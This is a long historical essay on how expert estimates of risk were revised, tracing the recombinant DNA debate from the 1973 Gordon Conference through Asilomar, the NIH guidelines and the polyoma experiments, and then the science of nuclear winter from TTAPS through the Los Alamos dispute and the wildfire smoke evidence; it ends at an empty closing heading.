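By then splicing DNA was becoming easy. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated a restriction enzyme, EcoRI, that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts. Any two such ends will pair, whatever species they come from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a meeting in New Hampshire, somebody in the audience called out that "now we can combine any DNA".

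Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. They got about half an hour on the last morning, when some participants had already left. Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and in their letter they warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". This warning, which set off the later events, was based on what the technique could do, as no harm had yet been observed.

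### The moratorium and the rules

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They wanted an international conference the following February but decided they had to act sooner, because other researchers were about to splice herpes virus DNA into plasmids.

In the letter that followed, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also wanted researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, because animal DNA often contains sequences like those of tumour viruses. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for such restraint since 1939, when a few physicists asked their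 colleagues to stop publishing on the atom. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 150 scientists attended the Asilomar conference from 24 to 27 February 1975. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Nobody had yet done the experiments that might have reassured him, so his change of position is very weak evidence about the danger. Watson later dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine.

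The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson made a more telling objection. He asked the panel that had drafted the strictest proposals how many of them had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague had brought evidence that K12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel's own report also included calculations of how unlikely K12 was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them, and similar reasoning prevailed only in 1977. Some of the later revision therefore came from experts absorbing what they had already heard in 1975.

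Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work could go ahead with "absolutely no hazard". He also pressed the idea that got the discussion moving again, which was to breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to live outside the laboratory so that an escape would matter much less. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the powers of the Secretary of Labor, which made them more determined to agree on something. The next day they approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with only four or five against, including Watson and Cohen.

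In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. They rated work with random fragments of mammalian and bird DNA as fairly risky, because such DNA was the most likely to hide a virus that could infect people. They recommended deferring three kinds of work entirely: cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might do harm. They called all these judgments provisional and wrote that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". They also listed unknowns, such as how long laboratory strains survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them.

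An NIH committee met the day after the conference and spent most of the year turning the statement into guidelines, which the director, Donald Fredrickson, issued in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical containment, from P1 to the strictest, P4, and three levels of biological containment based on Brenner's idea. EK1 meant ordinary K12. EK2 meant the weakened K12 with the one-in-100-million survival rate. It needed nutrients it would rarely find in nature, and sunlight and bile would kill it. EK3 required confirming this weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

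A dense culture has roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so spilling a teaspoonful of ordinary K12 would release billions of cells. A spill of the same amount of EK2 culture would leave about 50 survivors. Spilling ten litres of EK2 culture would still leave around 100,000, so it made sense to treat large cultures separately.

### What lowered the estimate

The clearest evidence came from tests that Anderson and H. Williams Smith published in *Nature* in June 1975, in which volunteers drank billions of K12 cells. The bacteria disappeared from their stools within about a week, and the plasmids seldom moved to other bacteria. K12 had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost the ability to live in the human gut.

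Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama changed his mind more than almost anyone. In August 1974 he sent a 16-page memorandum to molecular biologists around the world, arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's. He spent much of the next two years breeding a crippled K12 for the EK2 level and saw firsthand how hard it was for the strain to survive at all. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that foreign DNA in these bacteria posed no danger to anybody, except perhaps an extremely careless worker. I give his letter more weight than Watson's complaint because he had started out more worried than most and had done the experiments himself.

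In June 1977 the NIH brought specialists in infectious disease to a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether an inserted gene could turn K12 into a pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, hold on to the intestinal wall, outgrow its rivals, do damage and pass to the next person. K12 lacks most of these abilities, and each may depend on several genes. Researchers had deliberately given it known virulence genes from disease-causing bacteria and had still not produced a fully pathogenic strain, so a stray fragment of frog or fly DNA was very unlikely to produce one.

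Others soon overstated what the experts had agreed on. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that DNA inserts could not convert K12 into an *epidemic* pathogen. In his summary, Talbot described a consensus that K12 "is a harmless organism" which recombinant DNA cannot make pathogenic. This broader version leaves out the possibility that a laboratory worker could fall ill without infecting anyone else. It also leaves out the chance that K12 might transfer its plasmid to a tougher strain, and at least one participant, Richard Goldstein, wrote to Fredrickson afterwards that the workshop had not settled this. Outsiders could not easily check what had been agreed, because the papers came out in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* only in May 1978, nearly a year after the chairman's summary.

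In 1977 Phillip Sharp, Richard Roberts and their colleagues discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain long interruptions, now called *introns*. An animal cell copies the whole gene into RNA and then cuts the introns out. Bacteria cannot do this to animal genes, so most animal genes inserted whole will not yield a working protein. This greatly weakened the fear that random fragments of animal DNA would accidentally cause bacteria to make poisons. It gave no protection against bacterial toxin genes, which have no introns, or against a scientist who removed the introns first. By 1983 researchers had made bacteria produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon by supplying the genes without their introns.

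Also in 1977, Cohen and Shing Chang showed that EcoRI can cut and rejoin DNA inside living *E. coli*, so a bacterium can make the kind of hybrid that Cohen and Boyer had made in a test tube. They had treated the bacteria chemically to make them take up DNA, so the experiment showed that such hybrids can form, but not how often they form in the human gut. It therefore gave only limited support to the attractive argument that bacteria have been making such hybrids for millions of years in intestines full of dead cells, and that humans have already survived exposure to them, much as the Moon has survived cosmic rays.

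None of this tested the original fear, a tumour virus in a gut bacterium. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested it with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very readily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Mice make antibodies to even a slight infection, so a blood test would reveal one. The work had to wait for a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and early in 1978 a local resident sued unsuccessfully to stop it.

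Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put the complete DNA of polyoma virus into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K12, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice became infected. The team also tested purified DNA and a second carrier, a virus that infects bacteria. Polyoma's DNA is a closed loop, and a single copy, cut open and spliced into other DNA, caused no infection. When they spliced in two copies end to end, an intact loop could form by recombination, and some of the injected material did infect mice, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

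The researchers who ran the polyoma experiment published their results in March 1979 and concluded that putting a virus's genes into *E. coli* is a very poor way of spreading the virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* later that year that the positive results showed spliced DNA could carry an infection. They had a point about the spliced DNA that contained two copies of the viral genes, but nobody had doubted that intact viral DNA can infect an animal when injected. The fear was that bacteria would spread the infection better than the virus itself could, and the experiment is strong evidence against that, at least for polyoma in weakened bacteria.

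### A retraction that nobody signed

While the evidence was coming in, members of Congress introduced bills on recombinant DNA, 16 of them in 1977 alone. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have halted the research until someone had assessed the risks. Scientists organized against the bills, including participants in the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had raised the alarm in 1973. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 participants in the June 1977 conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the main Senate bill, Edward Kennedy's.

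Berg wanted the eleven signatories of 1974 to make a public statement too. On 13 September, Berg (1977) sent one of them, Daniel Nathans, four versions of a joint statement that drew on drafts by two others, David Hogness and Cohen. Norton Zinder had suggested waiting until "some of the smoke has cleared", and Berg had just heard that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill. Berg wrote that if the other bills failed as well, the matter might die and "our public statement would be unnecessary".

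The wording became firmer over the next five months. In his draft of September 1977, Berg called the earlier fear that new genes would spread from *E. coli* "premature, and probably, unwarranted". He saw "little or no likelihood" that K12 could become infectious, but acknowledged that more experiments were needed on how well other recombinant organisms survive and how often species exchange genes in nature. The February 1978 version dropped that acknowledgment and stated that K12 could not become infectious. Its signatories were to declare their earlier apprehensions "exaggerated and unwarranted" and new legislation "undesirable and unnecessary".

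No decisive experiment on the hazards came out in between, and the polyoma results were still a year away. Berg did add that more than 250 investigations had shown no sign of harm, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Even if each investigation had a one in 80 chance of causing harm, 250 of them would cause none about one time in 20. The case for K12 rested on what specialists knew about the strain, and they had already known nearly all of it in September.

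Berg and his colleagues apparently never published the statement. The National Library of Medicine catalogues the 1978 text as a *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*. It is unsigned, and no signed version has come to light. Nathans is the only intended signatory known to have approved it. In a reply of 14 February, Nathans (1978) agreed with the letter and thought it timely, since two congressmen had just drafted another bill. He also asked what Berg meant by a "radical alteration" in views of gene function, whether anybody had really isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin (chemists had built it from scratch), and whether they might leave out the reference to public anxiety.

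The famous phrase is good evidence of what Berg thought in early 1978 and of what Nathans was willing to sign, but it does not show that all eleven signatories agreed. Berg certainly meant it. By September 1978 he no longer worried about the safety of most recombinant DNA experiments. He thought the signatories could hardly have acted otherwise given what they knew in 1974, but would not have called for a moratorium if they had had the later evidence.

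### How the rules came down

The dates when the NIH relaxed its guidelines come from Talbot and from Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

| Date | Change in the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least hazardous become exempt; a standing procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K12 experiments, which now need notice only to a local committee |
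| November 1980 | Lower containment and less paperwork for further experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still binding on institutions that take NIH money |

About 80% of studies used K12, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the rules within seven years of the moratorium. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to go further. In April 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee considered the proposal for most of a year, then voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines compulsory.

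The experts had become much less afraid of accidents with ordinary genes but stayed wary of genes that are dangerous to begin with. Even the committee members who favoured a voluntary code kept a warning against cloning genes for toxins or drug resistance in organisms that lack them. Berg's letter had listed these experiments first in 1974.

### Did politics outrun the evidence?

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright disputes that the rules simply followed the science. She argues that too much uncertainty remained throughout the period for the data to determine the right policy. In her account, the research community framed the problem at Asilomar as a technical one for itself to solve, and then narrowed it. The hazards raised in 1974 included toxins, cancer, drug resistance, gene transfer to wild bacteria, and harm to laboratory staff. At a series of expert meetings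 in 1976 and 1977, the main topic became whether *E. coli* K12 could cause an epidemic, the fear about which scientists could be most reassuring. One participant at the first of these meetings, in Bethesda, said that they were dealing with "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

Wright's best evidence that the data alone did not set the rules is her comparison with Britain. British scientists had the same data as the Americans, but the British advisory group included trade unionists who spoke for laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After 1978 the two converged again, under pressure to deregulate and to keep up with foreign competitors.

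Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy, sat on the citizens' board that reviewed the research for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, and later on the NIH advisory committee. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) he complained that the NIH loosened its rules faster than anyone tested the risks. The dates support his complaint. The NIH issued its first big relaxation in December 1978, proposed a programme to assess the risks in April 1979 and finalized the plan that September. It also relaxed the rules before the polyoma results were published, though it had already consulted virologists at a separate workshop.

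Commercial interest in recombinant DNA began early. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech to commercialize it. Cohen and Boyer had both signed Berg's letter. In August 1977 Fornell (1977), a patents officer at the University of Minnesota, wrote to his counterpart in the federal health department about which of the bills before Congress most deserved the university's efforts. Fornell's letter shows that people with a commercial stake were following the legislation closely, but not that they changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Most of the specialists at Falmouth did not stand to get rich from the technique.

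Critics at the time had also asked who should decide. In an open letter to the Asilomar conference, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves alone. The group's *Dealing With Experts* asked what lay beneath the experts' disagreements. These objections were about authority, so experiments with mice could not have answered them.

There is a strong reply to Wright and Krimsky about the danger itself. By 1983, Talbot could report that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones in over ten years without one demonstrated hazard. If a million of those clones had been independent trials, each with the same chance of starting an epidemic, the absence of any epidemic would put that chance below about three in a million. But they were not really independent, and few involved anything dangerous, so the figure is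 weak evidence about the worst experiments. A tiny rise in a common cancer would also have gone unnoticed. An epidemic is hard to miss, however, and none has occurred in the decades since, even as gene splicing has become routine in teaching laboratories and bacteria have made insulin for millions of people with diabetes.

That record cannot show that the experts' confidence in 1978 was justified. Whether it was depends on the claim, as with the atmosphere in 1945. By the summer of 1977 they had good grounds for saying that K12 would not cause an epidemic, but their grounds for saying that tumour-virus DNA in bacteria was harmless were much weaker until Rowe and Martin published. Wright and Krimsky are right that the NIH acted before it had the direct test, and that the political calendar influenced when scientists spoke and how firmly. But they have not shown that the judgment was wrong,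 and all the evidence since then suggests that it was sound.

### Fifty years on

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Nearly everyone there already accepted that ordinary gene splicing is safe. The themes were research on pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells, and organisms meant for release outside the laboratory. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

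The United States tightened some of its rules in 2025. In May a presidential order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful, pending a new policy. From June the NIH required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, and it began a broader effort to modernize its biosafety oversight. The 1976 guidelines, as amended, still exempted most K12 experiments, but researchers needed the NIH's permission to clone the gene for a toxin that kills at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight.

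## Nuclear winter

*Nuclear winter* is the deep cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Nobody can test it by experiment, as biologists could test hybrid bacteria by feeding them to mice and seeing whether the mice fell ill. Every forecast of it is a conditional estimate that assumes bombs have already fallen on cities. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the forecast as a whole has never been tested. Events have tested some of its parts, though, and most of the revisions since 1982 concern individual parts.

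### From the bomb to the harvest

A nuclear fireball radiates enough heat to ignite paper, cloth and wood kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires as it wrecks buildings. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires may merge into a *firestorm*, in which a single column of hot air rises from the middle and wind rushes in from every side. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of four decades of research, explains that a firestorm consumes all the fuel inside it and lifts smoke unusually high.

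The smoke's effect on the climate depends mainly on its *soot*, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. How much soot a fire makes depends on the fuel. *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, a 1985 international review by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), puts black carbon at about a tenth of the smoke from forests, a quarter to a third of the smoke from wood and paper burning in cities, and half or more of the smoke from oil, plastics and asphalt. A warhead that hit a missile silo on a prairie would therefore affect the climate far less than one that hit a city.

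How long the soot stays in the air depends on its height. In the *troposphere*, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within weeks. In the *stratosphere* above, where there is almost no rain, it can stay for years. Soot can also rise into the stratosphere without a fire beneath it, because sunlight heats the black particles and they warm the surrounding air, which rises and carries them up. Atmospheric scientists call this *self-lofting*.

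The share of sunlight that gets through a layer of soot is roughly

$$e^{-km}$$

where $m$ is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and $k$ measures how strongly it absorbs light. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, used a value for $k$ of 6.21 square metres per gram. Five million tonnes of soot, spread evenly around the Earth, comes to only a hundredth of a gram per square metre, and it would absorb about 6% of the light from an overhead sun. A layer of 150 million tonnes would absorb about 84%. Thirty times as much soot blocks only fourteen times as much light, because the first tonnes do the most harm. For the same reason, a war with a third of the smoke would cause more than a third of the darkness.

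Land under the soot cools within days, and the oceans cool over months and years. Less water evaporates from a cooler surface, so less rain falls and the summer monsoons weaken. Crops can fail even without darkness or a hard freeze, because they yield little if the summer is shortened and the first frost comes before they ripen.

### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, $S$, is the product of five factors:

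$$S = A \times F \times b \times y \times u$$

Here $A$ is the burned area, $F$ the fuel load (the mass of burnable material per square kilometre), $b$ the fraction of the fuel that burns, $y$ the soot yield (tonnes of soot per tonne of fuel burned), and $u$ the fraction of the soot that rain does not wash out and that rises high enough to last in the atmosphere.

Suppose that India and Pakistan each drop 50 bombs of Hiroshima size on the other's cities, the war that most recent studies assume. Rough low and high values for each factor might be these:

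| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Burned area | 650 km² | 1,300 km² |
| Fuel load | 50,000 tonnes per km² | 200,000 tonnes per km² |
| Fraction burned | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soot yield | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **about 16,000 tonnes** | **about 4.2 million tonnes** |

The larger area, 13 square kilometres per bomb, is the area that burned at Hiroshima; about half as much burned at Nagasaki. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008), Toon, Robock and Turco calculated the fuel load as 11 tonnes per inhabitant plus 8,000 tonnes per square kilometre. The low fuel load corresponds to about 4,000 people per square kilometre and the high one to about 17,000. Half the fuel might survive if collapsed buildings smother the flames. The last factor has the widest range because specialists disagree about it most.

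No factor varies more than eightfold, but the high result is 256 times the low one. The high result would cool the world for years, while the low one would have no noticeable effect on the climate.

Both extremes require every factor to be at the same end of its range. If the factors varied independently, with every ratio within each range equally likely, nine results in ten would fall between about 70,000 and 1 million tonnes, a fourteenfold range. But high values tend to occur together, as do low ones, because dense fuel makes a hotter fire, and a hotter fire burns more completely and lifts its soot higher. (Intense fires may also make less smoke per tonne of fuel, which would offset some of this.) The extremes are therefore more likely than a calculation assuming independence suggests, and an average city is a poor guide to the effects of a war.

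### The first forecasts

Paul Crutzen and John Birks were studying how a nuclear war would affect ozone when they realized that smoke might matter more. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), they assumed that forest fires would burn a million square kilometres and calculated that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by "at least a factor of two" and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred. They did not estimate the resulting change in temperature, but they expected famine and disease to afflict nearly all the survivors.

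Researchers remained concerned about nuclear winter but soon came to see forest fires as less important than city fires. In *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, Crutzen, Galbally and Brühl (1984) also counted the fuel in cities and industry and estimated that the fires would produce more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke. In 1985 Small and Bush estimated that bombs on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less than earlier researchers had thought, although others questioned some of their assumptions.

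The name "nuclear winter" comes from *Nuclear winter* (1983) by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, who are known as TTAPS. They adapted models developed to study volcanic eruptions. Their climate model was one-dimensional: it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no seasons and no winds to carry warmth from sea to land. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, average light fell to a few percent of normal. Land temperatures dropped to about −20°C within a month or so and stayed below normal for most of a year. In another case, an attack of only 100 megatons, all of it on cities, made the land almost as cold.

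TTAPS called their results "necessarily imprecise" and warned that the oceans would reduce the cooling, by perhaps 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts, but readers tended to remember the −20°C figure. In the same issue of *Science*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and nineteen colleagues assessed how such cold would affect living things and wrote that "the possibility of the extinction of *Homo sapiens* cannot be excluded".

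### Reviews, and a milder winter

Two large reviews soon followed. The US National Research Council issued its report in December 1984. Its central estimate was that a 6,500-megaton war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, but it considered any figure from 20 million to 650 million plausible. It still saw a clear possibility of severe cooling across the northern temperate zone.

SCOPE drew on some 300 scientists from about 30 countries for its review and aimed for a middle course between the best and worst cases. It assumed a war of about 6,000 megatons and more than 12,000 warheads, in which a quarter to a third of the burnable material in the developed world's cities caught fire. After the first day's rain, 50 to 150 million tonnes of smoke would remain, containing about 30 million tonnes of black carbon. If that carbon spread over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere,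 it would cut sunlight there by at least 90%. In summer, land beneath the densest patches might cool by 20 to 40°C within days, and average temperatures across those latitudes could fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks. A war in winter would change the weather much less.

SCOPE assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50% of the smoke on the first day. This figure was close to a guess, and SCOPE called it "a major uncertainty in all current assessments". Researchers still disagree about it forty years later.

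Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, studied nuclear winter with a three-dimensional model that included winds, oceans and seasons. As they improved the model, the predicted winter became milder. Their 1986 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", reported an average summer cooling of about 12°C in the northern middle latitudes, compared with as much as 35°C in the first calculations. The cooling was smaller because the oceans kept the land warmer, the smoke was patchy, and rain removed much of it. They wrote that the original "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". Some people began to speak of a nuclear autumn instead.

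Thompson and Schneider's essay was only a partial refutation, because they still thought that the environmental and social effects might endanger more people than the explosions. SCOPE's second volume, on ecology and farming, had similarly predicted that starvation would be the chief cause of death. A cooling of 12°C in July would ruin a harvest as surely as one of 35°C. The famine scenario therefore kept nearly all of its support between 1983 and 1986, even though the extinction scenario lost most of its own.

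The five TTAPS researchers also revised their estimates. Their 1990 paper, "Climate and Smoke", relied on three-dimensional simulations by several groups instead of a single-column model. It projected that midsummer temperatures would fall by an average of 10 to 20°C in the northern middle latitudes, and by up to 35°C in some places. Thompson and Schneider's figure lies within that range. By then the two teams disagreed more about what to call the effect than about its size.

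### The Kuwait oil fires

Early in 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi troops created a natural experiment by setting fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan, Turco and others warned that the smoke might climb high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. In a television debate that January, Sagan compared the possible effect to that of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 led to a year without a summer. His opponent, the physicist Fred Singer, expected the smoke to rise about 900 metres and rain out within three to five days.

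Carl Sagan and Fred Singer both misjudged how high the smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires would rise, but Singer was much closer on the climate effect. The smoke rose several kilometres, well short of the stratosphere. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through it in research aircraft that spring, found that it absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. Temperatures there fell by several degrees. Hobbs and Radke judged the global effect insignificant because the fires emitted fewer particles than expected and the smoke was less black than expected, didn't rise far, and soon left the air. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed his forecast among his own mistakes.

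The measurements bear on two factors in the soot calculation, the soot yield and the height the smoke reaches. Each day the wells burned about 4.6 million barrels of oil, or some 600,000 tonnes, and gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot, a yield of roughly half a percent. SCOPE had expected burning petroleum to yield several times as much. The warning had also relied on self-lofting to carry the smoke to the stratosphere, but it did not.

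The Kuwait oil fires were a weak test of how smoke from a burning city would behave. Each well burned as a small, separate jet that mixed thoroughly with air, and no firestorm formed. Even if the wells had burned at their spring rate for all eight months, they would have released less than a million tonnes of soot, a little each day, whereas a war might release several million within hours. I think the episode is good evidence that the leading researchers were too ready to believe that smoke would rise, but poor evidence about firestorms.

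### Smaller wars and longer winters

Scouras and colleagues know of no comprehensive study of nuclear winter from 1994 to 2006. When research resumed, scientists had better climate models and turned their attention to regional war. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) estimated that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs dropped on the cities of two subtropical countries would put 1 to 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. Together, those bombs would have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals.

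Robock and colleagues put the upper figure, 5 million tonnes of smoke, into a NASA climate model that included a full ocean and an atmosphere reaching 80 kilometres up. They ran it three times for ten years each and compared the results with a run without smoke. In the runs with smoke, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C for several years and was still half a degree cooler after a decade. Rainfall fell by about 10%. The interiors of North America and Eurasia, where much of the world's grain grows, cooled by several degrees.

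The cooling in the newer model lasted so long because sunlight heated the soot and made it rise nearly to the top of the stratosphere. The soot's mass took six years to drop to about a third there, compared with one year for volcanic particles. Models in the 1980s either fixed the height of the smoke or had a ceiling too low for it to rise that far. The newer model had correctly reproduced how long volcanic particles stay up and how the climate responds to them, which is good evidence for its treatment of the stratosphere. But volcanic particles are pale and sunlight hardly lifts them, so that check did not test whether the model was right about the soot's rise, which caused the long winter.

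In 2007 the same researchers returned to a war between the United States and Russia and reported that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by 7 to 8°C. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a second model, in which soot particles grow into branching clumps and fall out sooner. Global temperature in the model still dropped by more than 8°C. For comparison, the world was about 6°C colder at the height of the last ice age than before industrialization.

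These two results agree closely, but the researchers gave both models the same 150 million tonnes of soot, so the agreement doesn't confirm that amount, which matters most. SCOPE expected only about 30 million tonnes of black carbon from a war with far more warheads. The larger figure is close to the 180 million tonnes of soot that Toon and colleagues estimated for 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, aimed at populated places in several countries, including China and India. Most studies of a full-scale war have since used 150 million tonnes as their standard case, and few have examined a war that produces 10 or 25 million. The physics of the stratosphere explains why nuclear winter looks longer than it did in the 1980s, but much of its greater severity comes from the choice of targets.

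In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies by modelling how six quantities of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that 5 million tonnes would reduce the calories produced by the world's farms and fisheries by about 7% over the first five years, and leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. That number would rise to 2.5 billion with 47 million tonnes, from a much larger war between India and Pakistan, and to more than 5 billion with 150 million tonnes.

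Xia's totals depend on human behaviour as well as weather. Xia assumes that international food trade stops, that each country uses up its stored food in the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Countries might do better than this if they ration food, feed grain to people instead of animals and plant for the cold, but they might also do worse, because Xia assumes that each country's food reaches the people it can keep alive, and leaves out fuel shortages, disease and civil war.

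### The Los Alamos dispute

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos examined the same war between India and Pakistan and wrote, "None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect." They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, rather than assuming a quantity of soot at a given height, and then used the results in a climate model. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removed it. The effects on global temperature were small and faded within five years.

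Their study narrowed the disagreement a great deal. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they found much the same climate response as earlier studies that had done so. One of these, by Michael Mills and colleagues in 2014, used the same climate model and found that the cooling reached 1.6°C after five years. So the two sides agreed about how soot at that height affects the climate, and 3.7 million tonnes is not far from 5 million. They disagreed about $u$, the share of soot that gets high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two models, traces the difference to how each group treats the soot and what kind of fire it expects in a dense city.

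Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in an American suburb, which had much less to burn than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes. Its air was dry, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat can push a plume several kilometres higher.

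The Los Alamos group responded in its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) with new simulations that used more fuel, in some cases dense enough for a firestorm. Little soot still reached the stratosphere. The group said the wind speed it had used, 2.4 metres per second, was low enough for a firestorm to form. It conceded that the effect of heat from clouds needed more work.

In a 2022 study, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps concluded that latent heating, the heat from condensing water, "is required for firestorm plumes to reach the stratosphere". If they are right, a simulation in dry air will keep the soot low however much fuel it contains, so adding fuel did not meet Robock's objection. The finding also counts against the assumption that every burning city lofts its soot. A plume in dry weather may stay low, and the moisture that lifts a plume also makes rain, which can wash the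 soot out.

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory then tried to settle the matter in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They also simulated individual fires, using a weather model. Their simulated smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos study, but the cooling lasted about four years instead of the 8 to 15 in earlier studies. It also depended heavily on how much there was to burn, since smoke from lightly built districts stayed low and had little effect. The results fall between those of the two sides and suggest that both may be right about different cities.

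### What wildfire smoke has tested

In August 2017 huge forest fires in British Columbia created their own thunderstorms, which carried smoke to the bottom of the stratosphere. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* recounts that sunlight then lifted it from 7 to 14 miles (about 12 to 23 kilometres) within two months. Pengfei Yu led a study of the smoke, with Robock as a co-author. Satellites could still detect the smoke more than eight months after the fires. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose higher, to about 35 kilometres.

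The Canadian smoke confirmed, as the Kuwait fires had not, that smoke can loft itself at roughly the speed the models give. Yu estimated that only about 2% of the Canadian smoke was black carbon. City smoke would contain much more, so it should heat up and rise faster.

The fires also revealed an error in the other direction. Their smoke disappeared from the stratosphere 40% sooner than a standard model predicted, apparently because reactions with ozone destroyed its organic part. How much this would shorten a nuclear winter depends on the proportions of organic matter and soot in smoke from burning cities, since soot survives these reactions better. Most studies have left out the organic part.

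Neither fire can be used to estimate how much soot a burning city would send to the stratosphere. The Canadian smoke got there with the help of a thunderstorm, which Los Alamos had left out of its simulations, but smoke from most wildfires never rises that high. The Canadian fires also put only perhaps 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, including some 6,000 tonnes of black carbon. A regional war, on the high estimate, would put up several hundred times as much black carbon. Wildfires have therefore tested what happens to soot once it is in the stratosphere, but Robock and Los Alamos disagree about how it gets there.

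### Motives on both sides

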